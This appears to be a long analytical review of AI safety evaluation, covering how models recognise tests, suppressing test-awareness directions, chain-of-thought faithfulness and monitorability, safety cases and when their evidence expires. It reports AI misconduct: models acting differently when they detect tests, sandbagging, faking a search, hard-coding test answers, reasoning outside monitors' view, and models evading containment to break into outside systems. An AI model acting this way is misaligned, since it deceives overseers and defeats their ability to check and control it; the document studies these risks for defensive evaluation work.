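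The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and they expect these differences can be fixed.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses from the agent's tools. When they gave this model the original records and a copy of the code, a judge model could no longer tell simulated continuations from real ones, and picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time. Outside evaluators don't have the developer's private conversations. Forecasts from replaying WildChat, a public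 collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Replaying old conversations can miss rare failures, which is its most serious limit for a safety case. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million replayed ones. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that older models lacked. To study rare and severe behaviour, evaluators still have to construct situations that provoke it, and models recognise those tests most easily.

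### Suppressing the internal signal

Evaluators can also alter the model instead of the test. They find a direction in its activations that corresponds to being tested, much as a probe does, and subtract it while the model runs. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki's summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing one such direction reduced stated awareness of being tested from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

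This is useful evidence that the original score of zero was too low. The new figures may also be too low, because the model may still recognise some of the tests. If a model recognises the test in 40% of runs after the intervention, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 9% of all runs, then it misbehaves in 15% of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test. The intervention can also damage the network, which may cause some of the extra misbehaviour. Evaluators can check for this by subtracting an unrelated direction of the same strength and seeing whether behaviour also gets worse.

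Suppression also works differently at different sizes. Singh and Chaudhary tried it on 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests, along with a second method in which another model rewrote the prompt to remove telltale wording. These are the percentages of prompts that each model then classified as real use, with the smallest model first:

| Model | Rewriting | Suppression | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
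| Gemma 3, 1B | 46.5 | 17.5 | 66.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5 | 23.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 56.0 | 15.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 39.0 | 25.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 40.5 | 39.0 | 70.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0 | 41.0 | 78.0 |

An evaluator who tried both methods only on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma would probably have abandoned suppression, although it worked about as well as rewriting on the 12-billion-parameter version. Even with both methods, between 22% and 37% of the prompts still looked like tests, depending on the model. The experiment measured only how the models labelled the prompts, so we don't know whether their behaviour would have changed.

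### Changing what models know about tests

Developers could make tests harder to recognise by teaching models less about them. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing details of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods from pre-training text. This would do little to stop a model from working out a test's purpose from its context, as the larger models in Singh and Chaudhary's study sometimes did.

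A perfectly realistic test would also fail to catch a model that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is sure that it is in real use, because the test would leave the model uncertain. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose making real use look more like a test, so that the model can never be sure. In the equation, this raises $a_U$ instead of lowering $a_T$. It might make a model behave better after release, but it relies on keeping the model uncertain, so it would have to keep working on models that are better at telling tests from real use.

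## Written reasoning as evidence of what a model is doing (2023 to 2026)

Much of the evidence that models recognise tests comes from reading their chains of thought. Evaluators also read this text for signs of cheating or deception, and developers run automatic monitors on it while agents work. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well we can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

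An evaluator who finds no plan to cheat in a model's reasoning usually infers that the model had no such plan. This follows only if the model would have written the plan down. The best reason to expect that is that the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, so a chain of thought is most informative on such tasks. Similarly, most people have to write out the steps to multiply two six-digit numbers, so their written work shows how they got the answer, but they can add 2 and 3 without writing anything.

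Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs and its reasoning reveals the cheating in a share $v$ of those. If honest runs always look clean, the chance that a clean-looking run contains cheating is

$$\frac{0.1(1-v)}{0.1(1-v)+0.9}$$

This is about 0.6% when $v$ is 95%, 5% when $v$ is 50%, and 10% when $v$ is zero and reading the text is useless. As $v$ fell, the evaluator would see fewer incriminating runs and could easily mistake the decline for better behaviour.

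### Cutting and altering the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The task is to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. A model with 175 billion parameters wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 is 7.2% and chose option D, 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose C, 4.67%.

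The answer changed, so the model was using the text. But the item also shows how the test can miss this. Lanham and colleagues say the model chose the option closest to 6%, but option D, 7.2%, is slightly closer than the one it chose. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have stayed with D, and the test would have counted its answer as unaffected by the reasoning.

They also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In the table, "effect of cutting" is the share of answers that changed, averaged over the cutting points. The last column follows from the two accuracies. For example, if a model gets 96% right both with and without reasoning, at least 92% of its answers must be the same.

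| Test | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Minimum share of answers unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0% |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 39% |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 37% |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 22% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 66% |
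| ARC-Challenge | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 78% |
| ARC-Easy | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 92% |

The model's answers depended most on its reasoning in the two tests where it was least accurate without reasoning. The accuracy gained from reasoning was a poor predictor of this dependence. Reasoning raised accuracy by only one point on LogiQA, but cutting the reasoning changed more answers there than on any other test except AQuA.

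To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that took less computation, the share of answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, perhaps because they couldn't yet use it well. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, larger models depended less on the written reasoning, and every model depended on it less when there were fewer numbers to add.

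### Need and honesty are different things

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the size comparison on three families of open models. In Llama 2, dependence on the written reasoning fell from the smallest model (7 billion parameters) to the largest (70 billion). In a Pythia family, the decline started at about 1 billion, so 13 billion is not a general turning point.

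Bentham and colleagues also noticed that weak models often favour one letter. A model that always answers "A" gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so its answers seem not to depend on the reasoning. To correct for this, they divided the share of unchanged answers by how often the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected measure followed accuracy closely ($R^2 = 0.74$, compared with 0.025 before). They cautioned against using it to judge whether reasoning is faithful, that is, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

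Their caution is right, but the correlation supports it less than it seems to, because the correction itself depends on accuracy. With four options, a model that knows every answer picks the same letter after shuffling only a quarter of the time. If reasoning never changes its answers, its corrected score is 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4. A model that always picks "A" gets 1 ÷ 1, or 1. The correction therefore gives accurate models higher scores even when reasoning changes no answers.

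A better reason for caution is that a model can write an accurate account of its reasoning even when it doesn't need to write one. The share of unchanged answers can't show whether the account is accurate, but it roughly indicates whether the model needs the text, which is the condition an evaluator has to check.

When a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text may omit the answer's real cause. Copying a hint, for example, requires no working out, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. The paper also cites a study by Young of 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, whose faithfulness scores ranged from about 40% to 90%. Training method predicted those scores better than size did.

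### Ability without written reasoning

Testers can measure how much a model needs written reasoning by making it answer immediately and raising the difficulty until it fails. The conclusion that a model can't do a task without writing is itself an inability argument, so the test needs as much effort at elicitation as any other capability test. If the tester's prompt brings out too little of the model's ability, written reasoning looks more necessary than it is, which is the more dangerous error.

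OpenAI's November 2026 study uses two proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. The first is the model's ability without written reasoning, which the study found improved as the base model's perplexity fell and with some changes in architecture. The second is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning text, such as writing it all in lowercase. A model that can control this text could make it less informative.

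Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at each of $n$ positions, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, or loss, that the scaling laws describe. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three tokens, the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. Perplexities are comparable only if the models predict the same text, divided into tokens in the same way.

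Reinforcement learning affected the second proxy. OpenAI found that it can raise controllability, as can training on text written by models. Earlier results had pointed the other way:

- In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found no meaningful loss of monitorability over two of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs, though it warned that much larger runs might differ.
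- In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models, which followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. In one open model with 7 billion parameters, controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

These results come from different models and training, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But by November, evaluators could no longer safely generalize from the March result and assume that more reinforcement learning would make reasoning text more trustworthy.

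### A warning before the method expires

A predictor like perplexity is useful because developers know it early. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training and doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. If loss also forecasts how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning, a developer could learn that a monitoring method is about to stop working before building a safety case on it.

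draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence for this relationship and asks all the leading developers to publish it for their own models. The ability would be expressed as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that a model can do without written reasoning. To take invented numbers, suppose this horizon is now 8 minutes and doubles with every fall of 0.05 in $L$. An hour is 7.5 times as long, or about 2.9 doublings, so a safety case that relies on reading the reasoning in hour-long tasks would lose its basis after a further fall of about 0.15. The developer should stop relying on it well before then, since a time horizon usually marks the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

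The forecast could be wrong, though, so the predictor also needs revalidation. Successive models differ in much besides perplexity, so a correlation across them doesn't prove that perplexity is the cause. Architecture is a more immediate problem. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped transformer", which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, a curve fitted to ordinary transformers would probably underestimate what Astra can do without writing.

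AISI, an outside tester, reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, based on its tests of unreleased models. The institute had described in May how it expected oversight to become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable have weakened since then, "some faster than we anticipated".

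The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be inadequate for its current uses within a year. That may be right, but those uses include tasks of very different lengths, and monitoring is unlikely to fail on all of them at once.

### What long tasks still reveal

A model that can solve a ten-minute problem without writing may still need to write during a task that takes days. There is good evidence that longer reasoning is more informative. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI used 13 evaluations to test whether a monitor could predict aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it had used a hint or cheated on a coding task. Monitors did better when models reasoned for longer, and in almost every setting they did much better with the chain of thought than with only actions and answers.

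For the same study, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pre-training compute varied a hundredfold. A smaller model that thought for longer could often nearly match the capability of a larger one that thought only briefly, and its reasoning was more informative. OpenAI calls the small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models was well off the trend.

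So written reasoning remains worth reading on long tasks, but a long task doesn't necessarily require the model to write down every decision. An agent that needs pages of notes to build a program may still be able to decide, without writing anything down, to copy the expected answers into the program so that it passes its tests.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this point mathematically. They split the information that the reasoning adds about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals, into two parts:

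$$I_{\text{output}} = I_{\text{property}} + I_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $I_{\text{property}}$ is what the reasoning reveals about the property the monitor looks for, and $I_{\text{rest}}$ is what it reveals about the rest of the output once that property is known. Suppose a program can use either of two methods and can either cheat or not, with all four combinations equally likely. If the reasoning reveals the method but nothing about cheating, the left side is 1 bit, but $I_{\text{property}}$, the term the monitor needs, is zero. If the model has to write in order to do the task, the left side is above zero, which is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to help a monitor.

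Models often write down more than they need to. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* says that monitoring on easy tasks relies on "models' propensity to yap". Training can strengthen that habit. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own output. This improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning text had become less informative through earlier training. The result is promising, but written reasoning is weaker evidence when a model produces it out of habit than when the model can't do the task without it, because later training could change the habit again.

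### What developers could publish

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already called the method promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Outsiders can't tell whether developers do this unless they publish comparable measurements. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five indicators, chosen from 21 candidates, one for each condition that monitoring depends on:

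| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in text and needs to for complex tasks | Access for qualified outsiders to the full text and details of the architecture |
| People can read the text | A legibility score on a standard rubric |
| The text reflects what the model computed | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
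| The text adds to what actions show | The monitor's performance with the text, compared with actions alone |

Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five, but each of the five had been reported by at least one company. OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and said the model could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it said the reasoning was still legible and informative.

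The proposal lets developers choose their own tests so that they can use the best ones available. This makes it hard to compare companies, or one company's successive models if the test changes. None of the five indicators directly measures how much a model can do without writing. Outsiders could investigate this with access to the text and the architecture, but a published score for this ability, reported alongside the base model's perplexity as draganover suggests, would show much sooner whether the first condition still holds.

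## How safety cases have treated the age of their evidence (2023 to 2026)

Publishing a warning sign, such as how much a model can do without written reasoning, helps only if somebody has to act on it. In a safety case, part of the argument would stop counting when the sign appears. Developers have written such rules since 2023, but most deal with test results rather than test methods.

A result is a fact about one model, such as its score of 40 on a set of hacking tasks. A claim about a method is more general, for example that a certain prompt and set of tools bring out most of what a model can do at hacking. An expiry rule for results requires the developer to rerun the test on the next model, while an expiry rule for methods would require the developer to check that the prompt and tools still beat the alternatives on that model before relying on the new score.

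### One branch of a cyber safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks in enough detail to show where each piece of evidence goes. It breaks the main claim into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. It also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

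One branch concerns a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The table lists the claims in this branch from the top down, and its second column states what each claim assumes about the model being tested.

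| Claim | What it assumes about this model |
|---|---|
| Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Nothing beyond the claims below |
| It poses no such risk through known kinds of attack | Nothing, because a separate branch covers new kinds |
| It can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level | A model that can't help with the easiest attacks can't help with harder ones |
| It performs below apprentice level on the exercises | Its score on exercises tracks its ability in real attacks |
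| Automated runs with some human oversight are a suitable test | The software and tools suit the way this model works |
| It scored below the threshold | The scoring recognises this model's successes |
| The testers did not under-elicit it | The prompts, tools and fine-tuning work on this model, and it isn't failing on purpose |

Five of the seven claims therefore depend on something that could change with the next model. The scoring claim is the safest of them, because the model either finds the string or doesn't, and scoring doesn't rely on an answer key written by an expert whom the model might have surpassed. The claim about easy and hard attacks is weaker than it looks, because people decided which attacks are easy. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, the larger models often failed to copy a sentence with a typo in it, which is easy for people.

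The last claim gets the most attention in the template. When the likely attackers are skilled, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep changing the prompts, tools and fine-tuning over several rounds, until the remaining failures look genuine and further effort brings little improvement. Testers do this on the model under test, so it is already a form of revalidation. It would catch a method that has started to lower scores, provided the testers also try the plain question.

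Other evidence for the same claim is inherently older. The template suggests that testers follow published elicitation guidelines, pass audits of their quality management, and watch leaderboards to see which techniques work on similar models already in use. This shows that the testers are competent and up to date, but the evidence is about what worked on earlier models. A conscientious team could pass every audit and still use worked examples that lower the new model's score by ten points.

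The treatment of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, has aged the most. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. By 2026 OpenAI had caught the released o3 doing it in one test scenario. The template relies on fine-tuning to expose a sandbagging model, on the grounds that the model couldn't resist fine-tuning without a sudden jump in ability. Evidence against such a jump can come from the scaling trend of the model family. So a claim about the new model rests partly on a curve drawn through older ones, which worked badly for the largest PaLM's task scores. (The template also suggests tracking prediction error, which changes more smoothly.)

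Goemans and colleagues explicitly assume, without evidence, that under-elicitation has only two sources: the testers' lack of rigour and the model's sandbagging. A method whose effect reverses with model scale doesn't fit either source well, since it could cause under-elicitation even when the testers are rigorous and the model isn't sandbagging.

The template does plan for change after release. The developer monitors for new kinds of attack, follows a written procedure for revising the case, and keeps an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Two of the listed defeaters are that harm could arrive faster than monitoring can detect it, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. An openly released model can't be withdrawn, so its developer has to plan further ahead in the safety case. These procedures respond to events outside the developer's test programme,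 such as a new style of attack, so they would not be triggered by a test that had stopped working without anyone noticing.

### Testing again after a set amount of growth

Company policies dealt with change mainly by setting how often to test. The early ones measured the interval between tests in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. If a developer finds a way to get the same result with half the computation, a run that uses the same amount of computation as before counts as twice the effective compute.

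The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* summarises OpenAI's original rule, which called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. OpenAI was to fine-tune the model for the dangerous capability before each test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind allowed more growth between tests but added a time limit. The last column of the table estimates how long each amount of growth would take if training compute grew tenfold every 1.2 years, the pace Kearns gives.

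| First policy | Growth between tests | Time limit | Time to grow that much |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | None | 4 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | 3 months | 9 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 (an aim) | 6-fold | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 11 months |

The real times would be shorter because effective compute grows faster than raw compute. Even so, Anthropic and DeepMind would usually have reached the time limit for a new test before the compute-growth limit.

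Another forum post, *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, preferred OpenAI's shorter interval. It pointed out that in-context learning had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so something else might change a model's risks within a threefold increase or less, making Anthropic's interval potentially unsafe. In-context learning isn't itself dangerous, so the argument shows only that such a jump in risk is conceivable, but a safety policy has to allow for that possibility.

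Shorter intervals would have helped with the trends that reversed in the PaLM results. The largest PaLM used almost nine times the compute of the next largest, and performance on Sig Figs recovered somewhere between the two. A developer who tested at every doubling would have had three more measurements in that range and might have anticipated the reversal.

But testing more often does not fix a bad method, because the developer uses the same method each time. In the invented example at the start, using method A to test four more models in between would probably produce a smooth series of scores from 55 to 78, making the developer more confident in a final score that is too low.

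Anthropic's October 2024 revision came closer to dealing with this by calling for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute in risky areas, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The second condition accounts for capability results going out of date when people learn to get more out of the same model. But there is no equivalent condition for a method that has become worse.

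These rules are no longer current. Anthropic's policy had reached version 2.2 by the time of a later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies. The earlier edition, from March 2025, says that testing usually takes place before deployment, during training and after deployment.

When OpenAI revised its risk framework in 2025, its models were changing often without full retraining. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company planned automated tests that could keep pace, supplemented by in-depth reviews, and could reassess a model if new data appeared. Automation makes it easy to refresh results but also to keep using an old protocol for years, so it matters a lot whether the in-depth reviews examine the protocol as well as the scores.

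### A margin that covers the next few models

Google DeepMind also uses alert thresholds, each set somewhat below a critical capability level, the level at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will not reach the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, a governance body such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council reviews and approves the response plan, according to the company's text as quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025).

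This is more candid than most approaches, because it says which future models the old evidence is supposed to cover. Whether it works depends on the size of the margin. Write $T$ for the critical level, $T_a$ for the alert threshold, $g$ for the tested model's elicitation gap, and $\Delta$ for the growth in capability before the next round. A model that scores just under $T_a$ has a true capability of about $T_a + g$, so later models stay below the critical level only if

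$$g + \Delta < T - T_a$$

The margin therefore has to cover both future growth and whatever the last test missed. A developer who bases the margin on past growth has covered only future growth, and may also have measured past growth with a faulty method.

The invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the critical level is 80 and the developer expects capability to grow by 23 points before the next tests, so it sets the alert threshold at 57. The small model scores 55 with method A, which triggers no alert. In the next round, the large model scores 78 with the same method, exactly 23 points higher. The developer concludes that the margin was right, but the large model can score 85. If plain questions give a good estimate of its ceiling, capability has grown by about 30 points and the margin was about 7 points too small.

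### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published a full inability argument about scheming. It covers the internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and aims to show that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer doesn't share. The argument goes like this:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
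2. In tests, the model does not show both. It lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. So it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument has the advantage of not requiring proof that the model's aims are good, which nobody knows how to provide. It also doesn't require every test to come out well, because a convincing failure by the model on either ability is enough. DeepMind published the tests along with the argument and listed some ways the argument could be wrong.

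*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of that case. Six reviewers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They first read the case separately, so that they wouldn't influence each other, and then went through it with Assurance 2.0, a framework for safety arguments that Bloomfield helped to develop. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the safety case authors' natural wish to show that it was. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

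The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but they wanted it to say how long it would remain valid and why. DeepMind had said that the argument would hold in the near future despite its known weaknesses, but had not quantified those weaknesses or explained why they were acceptable.

Their deeper objection is that an inability argument of this kind relies on weaknesses that the developer's other staff are trying to fix. Situational awareness makes a model more useful as a product, and so do some of the abilities that underlie stealth and deception. Safety cases in most industries rely on properties that the manufacturer wants to keep, such as the strength of a pressure vessel. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

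I think this objection is right, and the structure of the argument makes it more serious. While a model lacks situational awareness, the case has two independent supports, and the stealth tests are fairly trustworthy because the model lacks the awareness to sandbag them. Once the model has situational awareness, the case rests on the stealth tests alone, and they become less reliable because the model can recognise them and deliberately fail.

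Barrett and colleagues also judged that the results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the more important claim that the model lacks these abilities in real use. Much of this difference in support comes from elicitation. The reviewers found no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, and they couldn't tell whether the assessed system included the tools, long-term memory and other software that people would use with it.

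Some of the reviewers' other objections are less convincing. To show that severe harm doesn't require great stealth, they cite two accidents, the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 and Knight Capital's trading error of 2012. The CrowdStrike update supports their point, since it caused losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. But Knight Capital lost about $460 million, less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. They also judged the safety case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research.

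One risk they describe is that a model now in use could weaken the company's safety systems, either on purpose or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. A safety case for the later model would then need evidence about the earlier model's work, including any tests it wrote or graded.

### Tracing a change to the evidence it affects

Engineers in other industries also have to decide which evidence is still valid after a system changes. In 2014, Jaradat and Graydon proposed tracing each change to the evidence it affects, so that engineers don't have to repeat every test or assume that the old results still hold.

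Here is how tracing might work for the cyber safety case, with four pieces of evidence and three possible changes:

| Change | Human baseline | Marking | Comparison of elicitation methods | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New filter on users' requests | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| More thinking time | Keep | Recheck | Repeat | Repeat |
| New base model | Keep | Recheck | Repeat | Repeat |

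The filter changes nothing here because an inability argument has to hold without safeguards. The human baseline, which shows how well apprentices do on the exercises, doesn't depend on the model. It is worth paying for because it can be reused for several model generations if the exercises stay the same. The marking needs rechecking because a stronger model may succeed in ways the software wasn't designed to recognise.

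Tracing works best when changes are small and separate. A new generation of models usually changes too much at once, so nearly all the evidence about the model's behaviour has to be collected again, and tracing saves little work.

It also finds only the links that somebody has recorded. If the safety case records that the testers followed certain guidelines, but not which models the guidelines were developed on, that evidence stays marked as valid when the model changes. The argument needs a separate entry for the comparison of elicitation methods, naming the model the testers used for it. Testing on a regular schedule doesn't depend on such links, but it doesn't show which part of the protocol to doubt.

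### OpenAI's rules for training and release

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, sets out a third approach, based on events. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", which implies that evidence from the previous level may not carry over.

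*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's main rules for AI training safety. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A colleague from outside the group that wrote it then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem emerges that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

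This last rule can take effect much sooner than a test run every three months, but only if someone notices the problem. A model that scores 78 when it could have scored 85 doesn't draw attention the way one that breaks out of its test environment does.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers a model's path from research to employee use and then public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each transition. Before employees can use a model outside the isolated research environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitorability, partly by replaying records of earlier internal coding work. Before public release, it runs more tests and reviews alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

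OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In July, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI learned from this that old assumptions about safeguards can fail, and concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

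Neither 卜's summary of the September guidelines nor the two news accounts of the November document mention an expiry rule for evaluation methods, such as a date, model size or kind of training change after which the developer must validate a method again. The rules they describe call for new results at each stage and for a pause when somebody finds a flaw.

Some of OpenAI's practices partly serve the same purpose. Its monitorability tests check whether reading a model's reasoning is still an effective way to catch misbehaviour, so they test a method as well as a model. The September guidelines also call for teams to track metagaming, and this tracking can reveal that a behaviour test is losing its value. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment, so the attackers in that test improve along with the models the environment has to contain.

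For capability tests, the dissent report may be the best safeguard. Its author's job is to find weaknesses in the argument, and they could ask which model the team used when it last compared its prompt with a plain question. The rules as reported don't require the author to ask this.

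## Calculating what old evidence is worth for a new model

If a safety case doesn't say when a test method expires, someone still has to decide how far to trust the method on the next model. Reliability engineers face a similar decision when a power station replaces its reactor's emergency shutdown software. The old version has worked well for years. The new one has almost no service record, but everyone expects it to be better.

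*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out what that expectation justifies. Several rules already rely on it. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simpler approval process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

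The European code for AI developers also relaxes its requirements for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers don't have to publish summaries of their safety work for such a model. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that the model can skip independent outside testing, and that the comparison rests on benchmark scores and features such as architecture. If a benchmark has stopped working on the new model, similar scores could excuse the model from the tests that might have revealed the problem.

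### The worst case before any new tests

Littlewood and colleagues measure reliability by the probability that a system fails when called on. For a language model, the call could be a user's request, and a failure could be giving useful help with a cyberattack. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this probability depends on how testers define and score a failure.

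Suppose an assessor knows that the old system's failure probability is $p$. The no-worse confidence, $c$, is the probability the assessor gives to the new system failing no more often than the old one. The new system's expected failure probability is then

$$c \times (\text{expected value if no worse}) + (1-c) \times (\text{expected value if worse})$$

A cautious assessor who knows nothing else takes the largest value that each part allows. A system that is no worse could still fail with probability $p$, and a worse one could fail every time. The expected failure probability is therefore at most

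$$cp + (1-c) = 1 - c(1-p)$$

If the old system failed once in a thousand calls ($p = 0.001$) and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse ($c = 0.9$), the upper limit on the new system's expected failure rate is 0.1009, or about one in ten.

Nearly all of that limit comes from the 10% doubt about whether the old evidence transfers. Making the old record ten times better, with $p = 0.0001$, lowers the limit only to 0.1001. Cutting the doubt to 1% instead lowers it to 0.0110. An assessor would therefore do better to find out what changed between the models than to spend months refining tests of the old one.

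The assumption that a worse model would fail every time is extreme, and evidence against it would lower the limit a lot. If the assessor could show that even a worse model would fail on at most 5% of requests, the limit would fall to 0.0059. But the old tests can't show this, because by definition their results don't apply to the worse model.

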